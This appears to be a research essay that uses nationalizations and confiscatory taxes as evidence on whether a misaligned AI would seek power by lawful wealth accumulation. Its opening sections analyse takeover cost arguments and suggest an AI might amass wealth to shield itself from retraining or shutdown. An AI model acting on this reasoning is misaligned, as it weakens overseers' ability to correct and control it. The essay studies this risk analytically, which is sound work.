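# Nationalization, Confiscatory Taxation and the Insecurity of Lawfully Held Wealth

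## The cost argument and the objection from lawful wealth

Governments sometimes take wealth that its owners acquired lawfully. Mexico took over the foreign oil companies on its territory in 1938. Britain in the 1970s taxed the highest investment incomes at up to 98 percent. Russia prosecuted the main owner of Yukos, then one of its largest oil companies, and auctioned off the company's main production unit to pay a tax bill. Since 2022 Western governments have frozen assets belonging to Russian businessmen and Russia's central bank. Some owners received payment, some won arbitration awards that they struggled to collect, and others got nothing. Economists study such takings mostly for their effect on investment, because an owner who expects to lose an asset has less reason to build it up.

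The same insecurity bears on a dispute in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The dispute is about whether an AI whose goals differ from those of its makers would try to gain power over people. On one view, an AI with modest goals (goals that limited resources can largely satisfy) would find the attempt not worth its costs. Critics object that such an AI could get rich legally at very little cost. A possible reply is that a government can take back wealth that an AI acquired legally. The strength of that reply depends partly on how often and how successfully governments have taken back wealth.

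### Instrumental convergence and the cost argument

The worry about power-seeking AI starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals are easier to reach with more resources and more power. An AI that wants to make paperclips and an AI that wants to cure a disease would both benefit from money, computing capacity and time, and neither can pursue its goal if someone switches it off. So we can guess some of the means an agent will want even if we don't know its final goals. This literature uses "power" broadly. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses it for roughly anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, and his first example is money.

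An agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He grants that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence and proves a version of it for agents that maximize expected utility. But he also proves that no such convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations one cannot use the idea to predict what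 an agent will do without knowing what it wants. He argues that the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

The cost argument applies this gap between usefulness and pursuit to agents with modest goals. Its premises are:

1. The AI compares its options by their expected results and takes the best.
2. Its goals are modest, and it can already achieve most of what it wants with the resources it has or that people will give it.
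3. Seeking power over humans is expensive and may fail, since people and other AIs will resist, and an AI that loses may lose everything, its existence included.

If all of this holds, the AI does not seek power, because doing so would mean giving up a lot of security for a small improvement.

A little arithmetic makes the structure plain. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, breaks the choice into five factors: how good the AI finds its best alternative to takeover, how much it values the world after a successful takeover, how much it dislikes the things it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Simplify by folding the dislike of the means into the value of success. Let *W* be the value of success, *F* the value of failure, *N* the value of the best alternative and *p* the chance of success. Takeover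 is then the better choice only if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*.

If failure is worth 0 and success is worth 1, the condition becomes *p* > *N*. To use illustrative numbers, an AI that already gets 95 percent of what it could ever want needs a better than 95 percent chance of success, while one that gets 1 percent needs just over a 1 percent chance. Carlsmith makes the same point with a case he recalls from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, in which an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. He notes that the attempt would look much less appealing if it carried even a 1 percent risk of shutdown and a destroyed paperclip.

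How convincing the argument is depends mostly on its premise about cost. According to Carlsmith, the classic case for AI risk assumes a system so capable that it can take over very easily and by many different routes. Such a system is very unlikely to fail, so even a tiny gain is enough to motivate a takeover. He thinks a single system with that advantage is worryingly plausible if AI progress is very fast, but far from certain. The premise about modesty is also open to doubt. Bales points out that having more money usually helps achieve a goal more fully, so AI systems might seek enormous wealth instead of being easily sated, though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. The paperclip checker shows that even an AI with a small goal can use resources without limit if it cares about being ever more certain that it has succeeded.

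### The lawful route

The options considered so far for the AI are to do as it is told or to seize control. A third option, between these two, is lawful accumulation, which means gaining wealth and influence through work, trade and investment, without force or fraud.

Matthew Barnett raised this possibility in a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 post the day after it was published. He suggested that an AI could campaign for the right to own its labor, sell its services, and end up able to buy a "gargantuan number of paperclips". Barnett offered this as a reason to worry less about AI. He argued that violent takeover compares poorly with getting rich peacefully, because war is wasteful, other AIs would fight back, and a loser might face shutdown. He did not restrict the argument to agents with modest goals or claim that lawful accumulation is harmless. When another commenter pressed him, he conceded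 that his comment did not address a peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily hand over control to AIs.

A commenter in the thread under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* comes closest to raising this objection to the cost argument. The commenter imagines AIs that spread a new ideology until people willingly starve to feed a robot economy, and AIs that get politicians to legalize the heat from self-replicating factories, which then boils the oceans. The commenter admits that both scenarios are extreme. Barnett replied that he would count the factories as violent and unlawful, at least if bribery is illegal. The commenter then replaced bribery with legal lobbying, and the two never settled the matter.

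The objection is that the cost argument weighs against violent takeover but does not rule out Barnett's alternative, lawful wealth. Suppose such wealth would take the AI from 95 percent of what it could want to 98. That gain of 0.03 is far too small to justify a war, but a failed business venture would not get the AI destroyed. It would leave the AI about where it started, less the effort. If the venture has a nine in ten chance of working, it is worth trying as long as the effort takes away less than 0.027 on the same scale. Success would also strengthen Barnett's case against violent takeover, since the AI would then need a 98 percent chance of winning before a takeover was worthwhile.

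Carlsmith returned to these incentives in February 2025 in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, which compares an AI's best "rogue" option with its best non-rogue one. His example is an employee who can either keep doing her job or hack her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with about $10 million and living on the run. The example doesn't include a lawful side business, but with one she could become richer without hacking anything or leaving the country. It is unclear whether such a business would count as rogue for an AI, because Carlsmith defines rogue behavior as seeking power in ways that are problematic and unintended, and an AI's makers may not have intended it to build a fortune.

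The objection works only if two things are true. The first is that an AI gives up little by accumulating wealth. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow wrote in Carlsmith's thread in 2023 that a billion would help him pursue his ends, but that he values the time it would take more than the money. A modest AI might reason the same way and not pursue wealth. But Gallow has only one lifetime, whereas software can run in many copies, and the earnings can pay for the computers. Even a very small gain may therefore be worth the effort to an AI. This is a guess about future systems, and it fails for an AI that has no use at all for more wealth or has scruples about gathering it.

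The other is that lawful wealth has to amount to power over people. Bales describes a case in which AI systems become capable and numerous, run important economic and military systems, and use that position to acquire wealth. They could then plausibly control humans if they wished to, which he treats as a form of domination even if they never use the ability. Carlsmith adds, in a footnote to the 2024 post, that a takeover need not begin with an AI aiming at one, since the AI may only want somewhat more resources or freedom. Thorstad remarks that he very much hopes to be paid every month, and that very few people seek global power. A human who earns a salary is very far from having global power, but the objection is that an AI that earns tirelessly and can copy itself might gain such power without ever deciding to.

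### Two readings of reversibility

Lawful wealth, however, is only as safe as the state allows. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) opens by observing that governments past and present have routinely taken from their far weaker subjects. *Reversibility* here means a government's ability to take back lawfully acquired wealth. Two different conclusions can be drawn from it, and they are easy to confuse.

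On the incentive reading, lawful accumulation is not worthwhile for an AI because a government may take the wealth away, so the cost argument holds again. On the remedy reading, a government can undo the accumulation later if the AI's wealth becomes dangerous, whatever the AI expected when it began.

The risk of seizure can deter an AI from accumulating wealth without giving the public an effective remedy, and the reverse is also possible. If a state seizes a fortune only once a century but takes all of it within a week, an AI has little reason to limit its wealth, yet the public has an excellent remedy. A state that takes a little from every owner each year may discourage accumulation somewhat and still be unable to overcome a very powerful owner.

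Evidence for the incentive reading would therefore have to show how often states seize wealth, how much they take, and whether owners could see the seizure coming. It would also have to show that seizure is a serious loss to the owner. Losing only the gains is a mild punishment, because the AI in the example falls from 98 back to 95 percent of what it wants and has had the use of the money until then. The yearly risk at which accumulation stops being worthwhile would have to be calculated, but a government that wants to deter accumulation as well as recover wealth probably has to take more than the gains.

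Thompson's model treats recovery and punishment as separate. A superintelligent AI needs zinc, which humans own, and moves first by either buying or stealing it. If it steals, the humans can do nothing, or they can spend resources to retake the zinc and punish the AI, for instance with fines or limits on its electricity and computing. The AI's payoff is *S* for unpunished theft, *E* for trade and −*P* for theft followed by sanctions, where *S* > *E* > −*P*. The humans will impose sanctions only when the cost is less than the harm from the theft. If the AI expects sanctions, it trades.

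In the model, an AI that trades keeps what it bought. Reversibility removes that security, and an AI whose lawful earnings are at risk has less reason to prefer trade to theft. By the same logic, credible deals in *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* work partly by improving the best option open to an AI that complies. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues for legal rights on the same grounds, since they would give AIs a reason to avoid rebellion and theft.

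The remedy reading depends less on how often governments tried to take assets than on whether they succeeded, how long they took, what they spent or lost in the process, and whether the owners lost influence along with the property. Thompson's condition for sanctions applies to lawful wealth as well as theft, but with a complication. As an AI's holdings grow, leaving them alone does more harm, but so does seizing them, because by then jobs, tax revenue and public services may depend on the AI's businesses. A government could therefore have the power to act at every stage and still prefer not to.

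### Kinds of seizure, and whose wealth states have seized

The legal terms differ in what happens to the owner's title and whether the owner gets paid. *Expropriation* is the taking of private property by a state, with or without payment, as when a government forces a farmer to sell his land for an airport. *Nationalization* is expropriation that moves a firm or a whole industry into state ownership, as when Britain took over its coal mines in 1947. *Confiscatory taxation* takes most or all of an income or a fortune, as with the British rate of 98 percent.

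A *freeze* is an order that bars an owner from using or selling an asset but leaves title with the owner. A businessman under sanctions still owns his villa, for example, but may not sell or let it. *Confiscation* is the permanent transfer of title to the state without payment, as when a court hands a smuggler's boat to the treasury. Many of these measures depend on a *custodian*, an institution such as a bank or securities depository that holds assets for their owner. A government can order the custodian to block those assets. Euroclear, a depository in Brussels, holds most of the Russian central bank's blocked assets in Europe.

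The categories overlap, since a nationalization without payment is also a confiscation. A freeze, which leaves the owner's title alone, is the mildest in law but may be strong enough in practice. If the aim is to stop a dangerous owner from spending, a freeze that works immediately may be more useful than a confiscation that takes ten years in court.

All the evidence on these measures concerns human and corporate owners, because no state recognizes an AI as an owner. Corporations are the closer comparison because they are not human, can outlive their founders, and can spread their holdings over many countries. An AI owner would still differ from them in at least two ways that matter here.

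An AI would have no recognized legal title to its wealth. Barnett's scenario begins with AIs campaigning for the right to own their labor, so it assumes a change in the law. Until that happens, whatever an AI controls belongs on paper to its developer, a company or a cooperative person, unless it takes a form such as cryptocurrency, which anyone with the keys can spend. Seizure is easier in one respect, because an AI cannot sue for compensation as the oil companies did. But the nominal owner can sue, and before seizing anything the government has to find out that an AI controls the account.

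An AI's developer may also be able to retrain it or shut it down, whereas a government can jail an oil magnate and sell his company but cannot change what he wants. Carlsmith treats shaping an AI's motives as one of two main ways to keep it from going rogue, along with limiting its options. While the developer can still alter the AI, taking its money is a secondary remedy. Taking the money becomes the main remedy if the AI escapes the developer's control, which is also when its assets will be hardest to find. Tarsney lists preserving one's final goals among the commonly proposed convergent goals, because an AI that wants paperclips will get fewer of them if somebody makes it want something else. An AI with modest goals might therefore value wealth as protection against its own developer, and would have more to gain from accumulating it than those goals suggest.

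## Oil nationalizations from Mexico in 1938 to Venezuela in 2007

If corporations are the closest comparison for an AI owner, the international oil companies are the ones to start with. They held their fields under lawful contracts, spread their assets over several countries, and could often call on a government stronger than the one that wanted their property. Mexico seized its foreign oil companies in 1938 and kept the oil. Iran seized a British company in 1951 but lost control again within three years. Saudi Arabia bought out four American companies in stages in the 1970s. Venezuela took over projects run by ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil in 2007, and the companies were still trying to collect compensation in 2025.

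### Mexico, 1938

President Lázaro Cárdenas announced the takeover of foreign oil companies in Mexico on the radio on March 18, 1938, after months of conflict over oil workers' pay. AP (1938) reported that evening that it covered 17 British and American companies with investments of $400 million. Cárdenas acted by presidential decree, based on Article 27 of the 1917 constitution, which gave the state ownership of whatever lay under the ground. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian (*Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*), Mexican Eagle, a subsidiary of Royal Dutch/Shell, produced over 60 percent of the country's oil and American firms about 30 percent.

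The decree seems to have resulted more from the labor dispute than from any plan. A government commission found in 1937 that the companies could afford to pay $7.3 million more a year, the Supreme Court upheld the award, and the companies refused to comply. Maurer, in a seminar draft of *The Empire Struck Back*, explains why the American companies risked refusing. Their Mexican output had been falling since 1921, partly because salt water was entering the deposits, and by the companies' own figures their combined cash flow in 1936 was $7.0 million, less than the award would have cost. The one promising field, Poza Rica, belonged to Mexican Eagle. The American companies also had better assets elsewhere and wanted unions in places like Venezuela to see that they would not give in.

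After losing the fields, the companies tried to block sales of the oil with a boycott. Exports fell by half, and Nazi Germany became Mexico's main customer. But the courts would not enforce the boycott. An American federal court dismissed a suit over $1.7 million worth of oil that Mexican Eagle claimed, because Mexico, as a foreign sovereign, was immune. Belgian and Dutch courts ruled similarly, and a French appeal court made Mexican Eagle pay damages to distributors who had waited ten months for their oil. Meanwhile, Pemex, the new state company, turned to the fast-growing home market.

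Historians disagree about how hard Washington pressed Mexico. Its leverage was silver, which the US Treasury bought from Mexico. In 1936 silver brought the Mexican government 24 percent of its revenue, twice what it earned from oil taxes. According to the Office of the Historian, Secretary of State Cordell Hull announced an end to the purchases, but the American ambassador asked the Mexicans to treat Hull's note as undelivered, and opposition from the Treasury made Hull back down. According to Maurer, Hull did get the Treasury to suspend its purchases and cut the price it supported from 45 to 43 cents an ounce. He then used hostile bills in Congress as a threat while making sure none passed.

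The war in Europe shortened the dispute, since President Roosevelt did not want Mexico to side with the Axis. Sinclair Oil settled separately in 1940 for $8 million and 20 million barrels of oil at a discount. The other American companies held out until the U.S. government pressed them to accept terms that an American and a Mexican engineer had worked out by April 1942. Time's *Oil Soap for Harry* put the American total at $29,137,700.84, with the last installment due in September 1947. The British settled later and on better terms. Mexico wanted up to $150 million in new American credit, and Washington let Mexico's negotiator know that the British claims had to be settled first. Mexico agreed in 1947 to pay $81.5 million. Payments began in 1948 and came to $132.8 million by 1962, twenty-four years after the seizure.

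Whether the price was fair depends on what the companies owned. In *The Reply to Mexico*, Standard Oil, the largest American claimant, called the seizure the last of a series of confiscatory acts and complained that Mexico denied owing anything for the oil still in the ground. The historian Lorenzo Meyer accepted that Mexico had paid only about a third of what Mexican Eagle claimed, and considered this a national victory. Maurer compares the payments with what investors thought Mexican Eagle was worth. Its market value in 1936 was $12.2 million, and the payments, discounted to 1938 and adjusted for inflation, were worth $43.6 million, about three and a half times as much. The abstract of the published article, *The Empire Struck Back* (Maurer 2011), also concludes that Mexico more than fully compensated the companies. The 1936 share price may understate the company's value, because it already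 reflected investors' fears about Mexican politics. Maurer responds that oil shares everywhere fell with the price of oil, and that the companies kept drilling in Mexico for as long as they could find anything.

Pemex kept its monopoly, and in 1950 the United States gave up trying to reopen the industry. The state gained less money than one might expect. It had to subsidize Pemex in 1940, and by 1944 oil workers' real pay was about what it had been in 1937. The Mexican case supports the previous section's remedy reading better than its incentive reading. The government took control of the fields within days and never lost it, but an owner who eventually gets several times the market price, and keeps the money, is not much deterred.

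### Iran, 1951

Iran's dispute was with a single company, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP. The British government held a majority of the shares and appointed two directors who could veto any decision. According to the Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*, the company exported 338 million tons of oil from 1912 to 1951 and paid Iran £118 million. The British government received £175 million in tax and £49 million in dividends.

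Iran had already canceled the concession once, in 1932. Britain took the matter to the League of Nations, and in 1933 Iran signed a new contract that ran until 1993 and in which it gave up its right to annul the agreement by legislation. The Iranian Embassy's *Some Documents on the Nationalization of the Oil Industry in Iran* complained that under the old contract, all the company's property in Iran would have passed to the state for nothing in 1961.

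Iran kept its promise not to annul the concession for eighteen years. On March 20, 1951, the Iranian parliament completed passage of a one-sentence law nationalizing the oil industry throughout the country, and a second law soon afterward required the government to remove the company at once. The second law made limited provision for payment. If the company used its claim as a reason for delay, the government could deposit up to 25 percent of current oil income, after production costs, in a bank as security. Existing customers could keep buying the same quantities at world prices. Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that these compensation terms made the law "essentially confiscatory".

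The court never ruled on that because, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the case records, it found on July 22, 1952, by nine votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction. The 1933 contract was between a government and a company, so the court could not treat it as a treaty between two states. A company with a grievance against a foreign government therefore had to rely on that government's own courts, unless its home state was willing to use pressure.

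Britain was willing to put pressure on Iran and had better means of doing so than it had against Mexico. Iran sold nearly all its oil abroad and depended on a handful of companies to carry it. A US Senate subcommittee report, *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, describes how the major companies refused to buy Iranian oil and supplied Europe from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait instead. "Why should we buy it?" an Exxon executive asked the senators. Exxon had little reason to, since its contract to buy oil from Anglo-Iranian, the British company, was not due to start until 1952. Anglo-Iranian also advertised in newspapers around the world that it would sue anyone who bought the oil, and a British court in Aden awarded it the cargo of one tanker, the *Rose Mary*. The subcommittee thought that companies with concessions of their own also did not want to help a government profit from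 seizing someone else's. Smaller buyers could not fill the gap because, as Secretary of State Dean Acheson told his colleagues, only the majors and Anglo-Iranian had enough tankers.

The two sides came fairly close to an agreement. Washington and London proposed that the International Court decide the compensation. Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq accepted the court's role but wanted a different method of calculation and back payment of royalties, which Britain refused. Iran broke off relations in October 1952. By then the oil had more or less stopped flowing, and Mosaddeq's coalition began to break up.

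On August 19, 1953, a coup that the CIA and British intelligence had helped to organize removed Mosaddeq. Both governments denied their part for decades. The National Security Archive's *Iran 1953 State Department Finally Releases Updated Official History* (2017) notes that the State Department's official record of 1989 omitted the operation, which led its chief outside adviser to resign. The replacement, the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, Iran, 1951–1954, Second Edition* (2018), contains 140 documents on the planning and execution of the coup, which the CIA called Operation TPAJAX. Protecting an oil company was not the two governments' only motive. The Americans had warned Britain against using force in 1951, and they worried most that economic collapse, which the boycott had largely caused, would bring in the Iranian communists and the Soviet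 Union.

The new government settled within a year. A consortium of eight companies began running the fields and the refinery at Abadan. *William Fraser's Statement To AIOC Stockholders* lists the shares as 40 percent for Anglo-Iranian, which Fraser chaired, 40 percent for five American companies together, 14 percent for Royal Dutch/Shell and 6 percent for a French company. A telegram, *The Ambassador in Iran (Henderson) to the Department of State*, gives the compensation terms. Iran owed the company a balance on their mutual claims, and the company owed Iran £51 million that an unratified 1949 agreement would have brought it. These debts were offset, leaving Iran to pay £25 million, interest-free, in ten yearly installments from 1957. Discounted at 5 percent, the payments were worth about £18 million in 1954.

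Most of Anglo-Iranian's compensation came from its new partners. The Modern Review (1955), a Calcutta monthly, reported that they would pay the company 10 cents a barrel, up to $510 million. The company's *Agreement Reached with AIOC* (1954) explains that, given these payments and its 40 percent share, it did not claim for lost future profits.

Iran did not fully return to its 1950 position, since it now had legal title to the oil and half the profits, and the British company held less than half of a business it had once owned outright. But foreigners decided how much oil to produce and where to sell it until Iran took over operations in 1973. The 1951 nationalization mostly failed as an attempt by a state to recover control from a powerful owner. The company's allies could not get the property back in court, so they first stopped Iran from selling the oil and then helped to change its government.

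### Why the bargain shifts

The economist Raymond Vernon gave the standard account of why contracts like these seldom last. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), he called the arrangement an *obsolescing bargain*. Before anyone has drilled, the company is in the stronger position. The government does not know whether there is oil and lacks the money to find out, and the company can go to another country. The company therefore gets generous terms, which have to cover the cost of the dry wells as well as the productive one. Once it has found oil and built the pipelines, it cannot move them, and the terms that once looked necessary begin to look exploitative.

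Suppose an oil field costs $100 million to develop and then yields $40 million of oil a year at a running cost of $10 million. Before investing, the company might insist on keeping $15 million of the $30 million yearly surplus, because less would not repay the risk. Once it has spent the $100 million, it is better off staying for even $1 million a year than leaving. The government can then raise taxes until the company keeps almost nothing, or take the field.

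This holds only if the government can run the wells and sell the oil without the company. Mexico managed it because its own people bought more and more of the oil. Iran had the wells and the refinery but no tankers, and the companies with tankers jointly refused to carry its oil. An owner can therefore keep its bargaining power after the investment is sunk if it controls something else that the business needs and the government cannot seize. A government that needs new loans or investors has another reason for restraint, and Mexico needed both when it made its large payment to the British.

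A company that understands this risk will try to recover its money early or not invest at all. This is the incentive reading applied to oil companies, but an owner who expects to lose an asset eventually may still want it if it pays for itself first. According to the Encyclopaedia Iranica, Anglo-Iranian put about £22 million into Iran, and its shareholders had received £115 million in dividends by 1951. The investment would have been excellent even if they had received no compensation.

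### Saudi Arabia, 1972 to 1980

The Saudi state acquired more oil than Mexico and Iran had acquired, and with much less trouble. Standard Oil of California had obtained a sixty-year concession from King Ibn Saud in 1933 and shared it with Texaco in 1936. Exxon and Mobil bought 30 and 10 percent of the joint company, Aramco, in the late 1940s. Aramco held the rights to 444,000 square miles.

The American government was the first to try to buy Aramco. In 1943, officials in Washington feared that the United States was running out of oil and offered to buy the whole concession at cost. The companies refused, and kept refusing as officials lowered their request to a one-third share. According to the Senate subcommittee's report, the companies feared, among other things, that government ownership would put them "at war" with the rest of the industry. The Saudi king was in no position to make such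 demands. Pilgrim traffic and oil revenue had both dried up during the war, and his treasury depended on advances from the company and on British and American aid.

By the early 1970s, bargaining power had shifted from the oil companies to the producing states. Algeria, Libya and Iraq nationalized foreign oil holdings in 1971 and 1972. The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, proposed a milder alternative, which he called participation: the state would buy a share of the concession and the companies would stay on as partners. Under a general agreement of 1972, the state took 25 percent from the beginning of 1973, and its share was to reach 51 percent a decade later. After the oil shock of 1973, the Saudis moved faster. They raised their share to 60 percent in 1974, agreed the outlines of a full purchase in 1976, and completed it in 1980 with effect from 1976. A royal decree of 1988 set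 up today's Saudi Aramco to take over the operation.

The government never issued a decree of expropriation, and the United States imposed no sanctions. The price was low compared with the value of the oil in the ground, because the companies were paid for their installations but not for the reserves. For the first 25 percent they received book value adjusted for inflation. For the final purchase, according to Daniel Yergin's history of the industry, *The Prize* (1991), they received net book value, meaning what they had spent less depreciation. As part of the deal, the four companies continued to provide services for a fee of 21 cents a barrel and kept the right to market most of the oil.

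The companies gave up less by selling than it might seem, because taxation had already taken much of the value. By the end of 1974 the kingdom charged a 20 percent royalty and an 85 percent income tax on what was left of the companies' share, and it kept the 85 percent rate for its own oil company until 2017. The companies most needed a secure supply of crude for their refineries, and they still had that. The Saudis needed engineers and customers, and did not have to look for new ones. But the method is slow and needs a willing seller. The Saudi purchase took eight years from the first agreement to the last signature, with an owner that wanted to stay on good terms.

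### How owners claim compensation

In August 1938, in a dispute about American-owned farmland that Mexico had redistributed, Hull wrote that no government may take private property without "prompt, adequate, and effective" payment. Investors' governments have used this formula ever since. *Prompt* means without long delay, *adequate* means the full value, and *effective* means in a currency that the owner can take out of the country and spend. Mexico's payments were not prompt, though they were arguably adequate.

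Many states never accepted the formula. In 1962 the UN General Assembly settled on "appropriate" compensation, which each side could interpret in its own favor, and in 1974 it adopted a charter that left the amount largely to the law of the state taking the property. The argument is mostly about the word *adequate*. For example, a refinery might have cost $100 million, have a book value of $40 million after write-downs, and be expected to earn $15 million a year for another twenty years. A buyer who wanted a 10 percent return would pay about $128 million for it. The Saudis paid on something like book value, and investors' lawyers argue for a price based on future earnings.

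Investment treaties gave investors a way around the obstacle that defeated Britain in 1952. West Germany and Pakistan signed the first modern one in 1959, and states have since signed thousands more. Each government promises to pay the other's investors market value if it expropriates them, and agrees in advance to arbitration, so an investor can bring a claim in its own name. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body created by a 1965 convention. Usually each side appoints one arbitrator and a third presides. The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, then whether the state broke its promise, then how much the state owes. The loser can ask a committee to annul the award on a few narrow grounds, such as a failure to give reasons, but cannot appeal errors of fact or law. An investor whose contract with a state oil company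 includes an arbitration clause can also bring a separate claim against the state company.

An investor that wins an arbitration award still has to collect it. Members of the ICSID convention must treat the monetary part of an award like a final judgment of their own courts, but the convention does not change their rules on state immunity, which protect things like embassies, warships and usually a central bank's reserves. The creditor therefore has to find property that the state uses for business. States do not keep much of that abroad in their own names. Their companies may, but then the creditor must persuade a judge that the company and the state are the same debtor. Former shareholders of Yukos have been searching for Russian assets in this way for years. Even so, the position of investors has changed greatly since Mexico's nationalization. Maurer ends his draft by arguing that the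 1930s differ from the present because courts then refused to use their authority against foreign governments, not because of ideology or relative power.

### Venezuela, 2007 to 2026

Venezuela had already nationalized its oil once, on January 1, 1976, and paid the companies about $1 billion. In the 1990s it invited them back to develop the Orinoco Belt, whose oil is so heavy that it hardly flows. The companies built expensive plants that process the oil for refineries. To make this worthwhile, the state offered low royalties, at first only 1 percent. This was a clear case of an obsolescing bargain. Once the plants were running and the oil price was rising, President Hugo Chávez's government raised the royalty to 16⅔ percent in 2004. A new extraction tax took the combined rate to a third in 2006, and the income tax on the projects went from 34 to 50 percent in 2007.

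Venezuela seized control of the Orinoco projects through Decree-Law 5,200 of February 26, 2007, which ordered them to convert into joint companies in which the state oil company, PDVSA, held at least 60 percent. Chevron, Total, Statoil and BP accepted smaller shares. ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil did not, and by the end of June they had lost their entire stakes. ConocoPhillips had held half of one Orinoco project, 40 percent of another, and about a third of an offshore field.

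Their home government did not act for them as Hull had done, so the companies pursued legal claims. In January 2008 ExxonMobil persuaded a London judge to freeze up to $12 billion of PDVSA's assets worldwide, but a second judge lifted the order in March. Arbitrators under the contract awarded ExxonMobil $908 million at the end of 2011. An ICSID tribunal awarded it $1.6 billion in 2014, but in 2017 a committee annulled most of that award because the tribunal had not properly explained why it disregarded a price cap in the contract. The rehearing in 2023 left ExxonMobil with about $77 million beyond the contract award.

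ConocoPhillips did much better on paper. It filed its ICSID claim in November 2007. In 2013 the tribunal's majority found that Venezuela had not negotiated in good faith over compensation at market value, which made the expropriation unlawful. It also decided to value the projects as of the date of the award instead of 2007, so the high oil prices in between counted in the company's favor. In March 2019 the tribunal awarded $8.7 billion, which it corrected a few months later to about $8.5 billion plus interest. In January 2025 a committee rejected Venezuela's request to annul the award.

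The awards were hard to collect. ConocoPhillips had the most success, with a separate $2 billion award against PDVSA that it won under the contracts in April 2018. Within weeks it got court orders against PDVSA's oil and storage terminals on the Dutch Caribbean islands, which Venezuela needed for its exports. By August PDVSA had agreed to pay in full, but it defaulted after paying about $750 million.

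The largest asset within creditors' reach was Citgo, a US refining company that PDVSA owns through a Delaware holding company. The first creditor to pursue it was Crystallex, a Canadian mining firm with a $1.2 billion award against Venezuela for taking its gold project. In 2018 Judge Leonard Stark ruled that the state controlled PDVSA so closely that Crystallex could pursue PDVSA's shares in the holding company, and a higher court agreed the next year. Other creditors followed, including ConocoPhillips, and the claims reached nearly $19 billion. In November 2025 Stark approved a sale to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott, for $5.9 billion. The court pays creditors in order of priority, so those with low priority can expect little or nothing from the sale. Venezuela's side appealed, and Amber needed a license from the US Treasury to close the sale.

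Meanwhile Venezuela's output fell from well over 2 million barrels a day in 2007 to about half a million in 2020, as PDVSA became less able to produce the oil it controlled. Years of neglect caused much of the decline, and American sanctions from 2019 on caused a good part of the rest. In January 2026, less than four weeks after US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, the National Assembly amended the oil law to let private companies run fields and sell the oil themselves, cap royalties at 30 percent, and allow investors to take disputes to independent arbitration. The arbitration clause is an attempt at a credible commitment to investors, but the country's record makes that commitment harder to believe. That same month ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, told President Trump that Venezuela had seized his company's assets twice and that, as things stood, the country was "uninvestable".

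## Taxes that took most of a fortune or an income: Japan, Britain and Sweden

Venezuela and Saudi Arabia were taxing the oil companies heavily before they finished taking over the fields. A tax can take much of what a nationalization would, without compensation, and many investment treaties exclude taxation from most of their protections. After the Second World War, Japan used a single tax to take most of the wealth in the country's largest private fortunes. In the 1970s, Britain and Sweden set tax rates that looked just as severe but took much less.

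### Japan's levy of 1946–47

Japan's levy grew out of the American-led occupation. On November 24, 1945, according to the National Diet Library's *Economic Reconstruction*, occupation headquarters ordered the Japanese government to tax wartime profits and stop paying wartime compensation. The government did both, and also wrote a tax on nearly everything individuals owned. Emperor Hirohito signed the Government of Japan's *Capital Levy Law* (1946), as did Ishibashi Tanzan, a finance minister who opposed much of the occupation's anti-inflation policy.

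By then the banks held most of the country's cash. In February 1946 the government froze bank deposits and replaced the banknotes, as part of what Japan's Ministry of Finance calls the postwar government's first comprehensive economic policy. People had to deposit their old notes in frozen accounts, from which they could draw only a few hundred yen a month. The law taxed each household on its wealth at midnight on March 3, 1946, just after the old notes stopped being legal tender and eight months before the law appeared.

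Households with 100,000 yen or less paid nothing. Employers at the time could pay a worker only 500 yen a month in usable notes, so the exemption equaled more than sixteen years of such pay. Above it the rate rose in fourteen steps, from 25 percent to 90 percent on anything over 15 million yen. A household with 1 million yen paid as follows:

| Slice of the fortune (yen) | Rate | Tax (yen) |
|---|---|---|
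| First 100,000 | 0% | 0 |
| 100,000–200,000 | 25% to 50%, in six steps | 41,000 |
| 200,000–300,000 | 55% | 55,000 |
| 300,000–500,000 | 60% | 120,000 |
| 500,000–1,000,000 | 65% | 325,000 |
| Total | | 541,000 |

This household's *marginal* rate, the rate on its last yen, was 65 percent. Its *average* rate, the tax divided by the whole fortune, was 54 percent. The average rate on a fortune of 15 million yen was 81 percent. The imperial household paid the most, about 3.3 billion of its 3.7 billion yen.

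The law included measures against common ways of avoiding the tax. It treated gifts made since November 15, 1945 as still belonging to the giver, and made the recipient jointly liable for the tax. An owner could object to the official valuation, but had to pay in the meantime. If he insisted that a house was worth less, the government could make him sell it to the state at the price he claimed, and could pay him in bonds. Owners who were short of cash could pay from frozen deposits or hand over property instead.

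A summary of the parliamentary debate, published with the text of the Government of Japan's *財産税法* (Property Tax Law, 1946), gives the expected yield of the tax as about 43.5 billion yen, roughly 9 percent of national product in that fiscal year. The yield as a share of household wealth is harder to state, because the law valued many goods at controlled prices and the yen was losing value every month.

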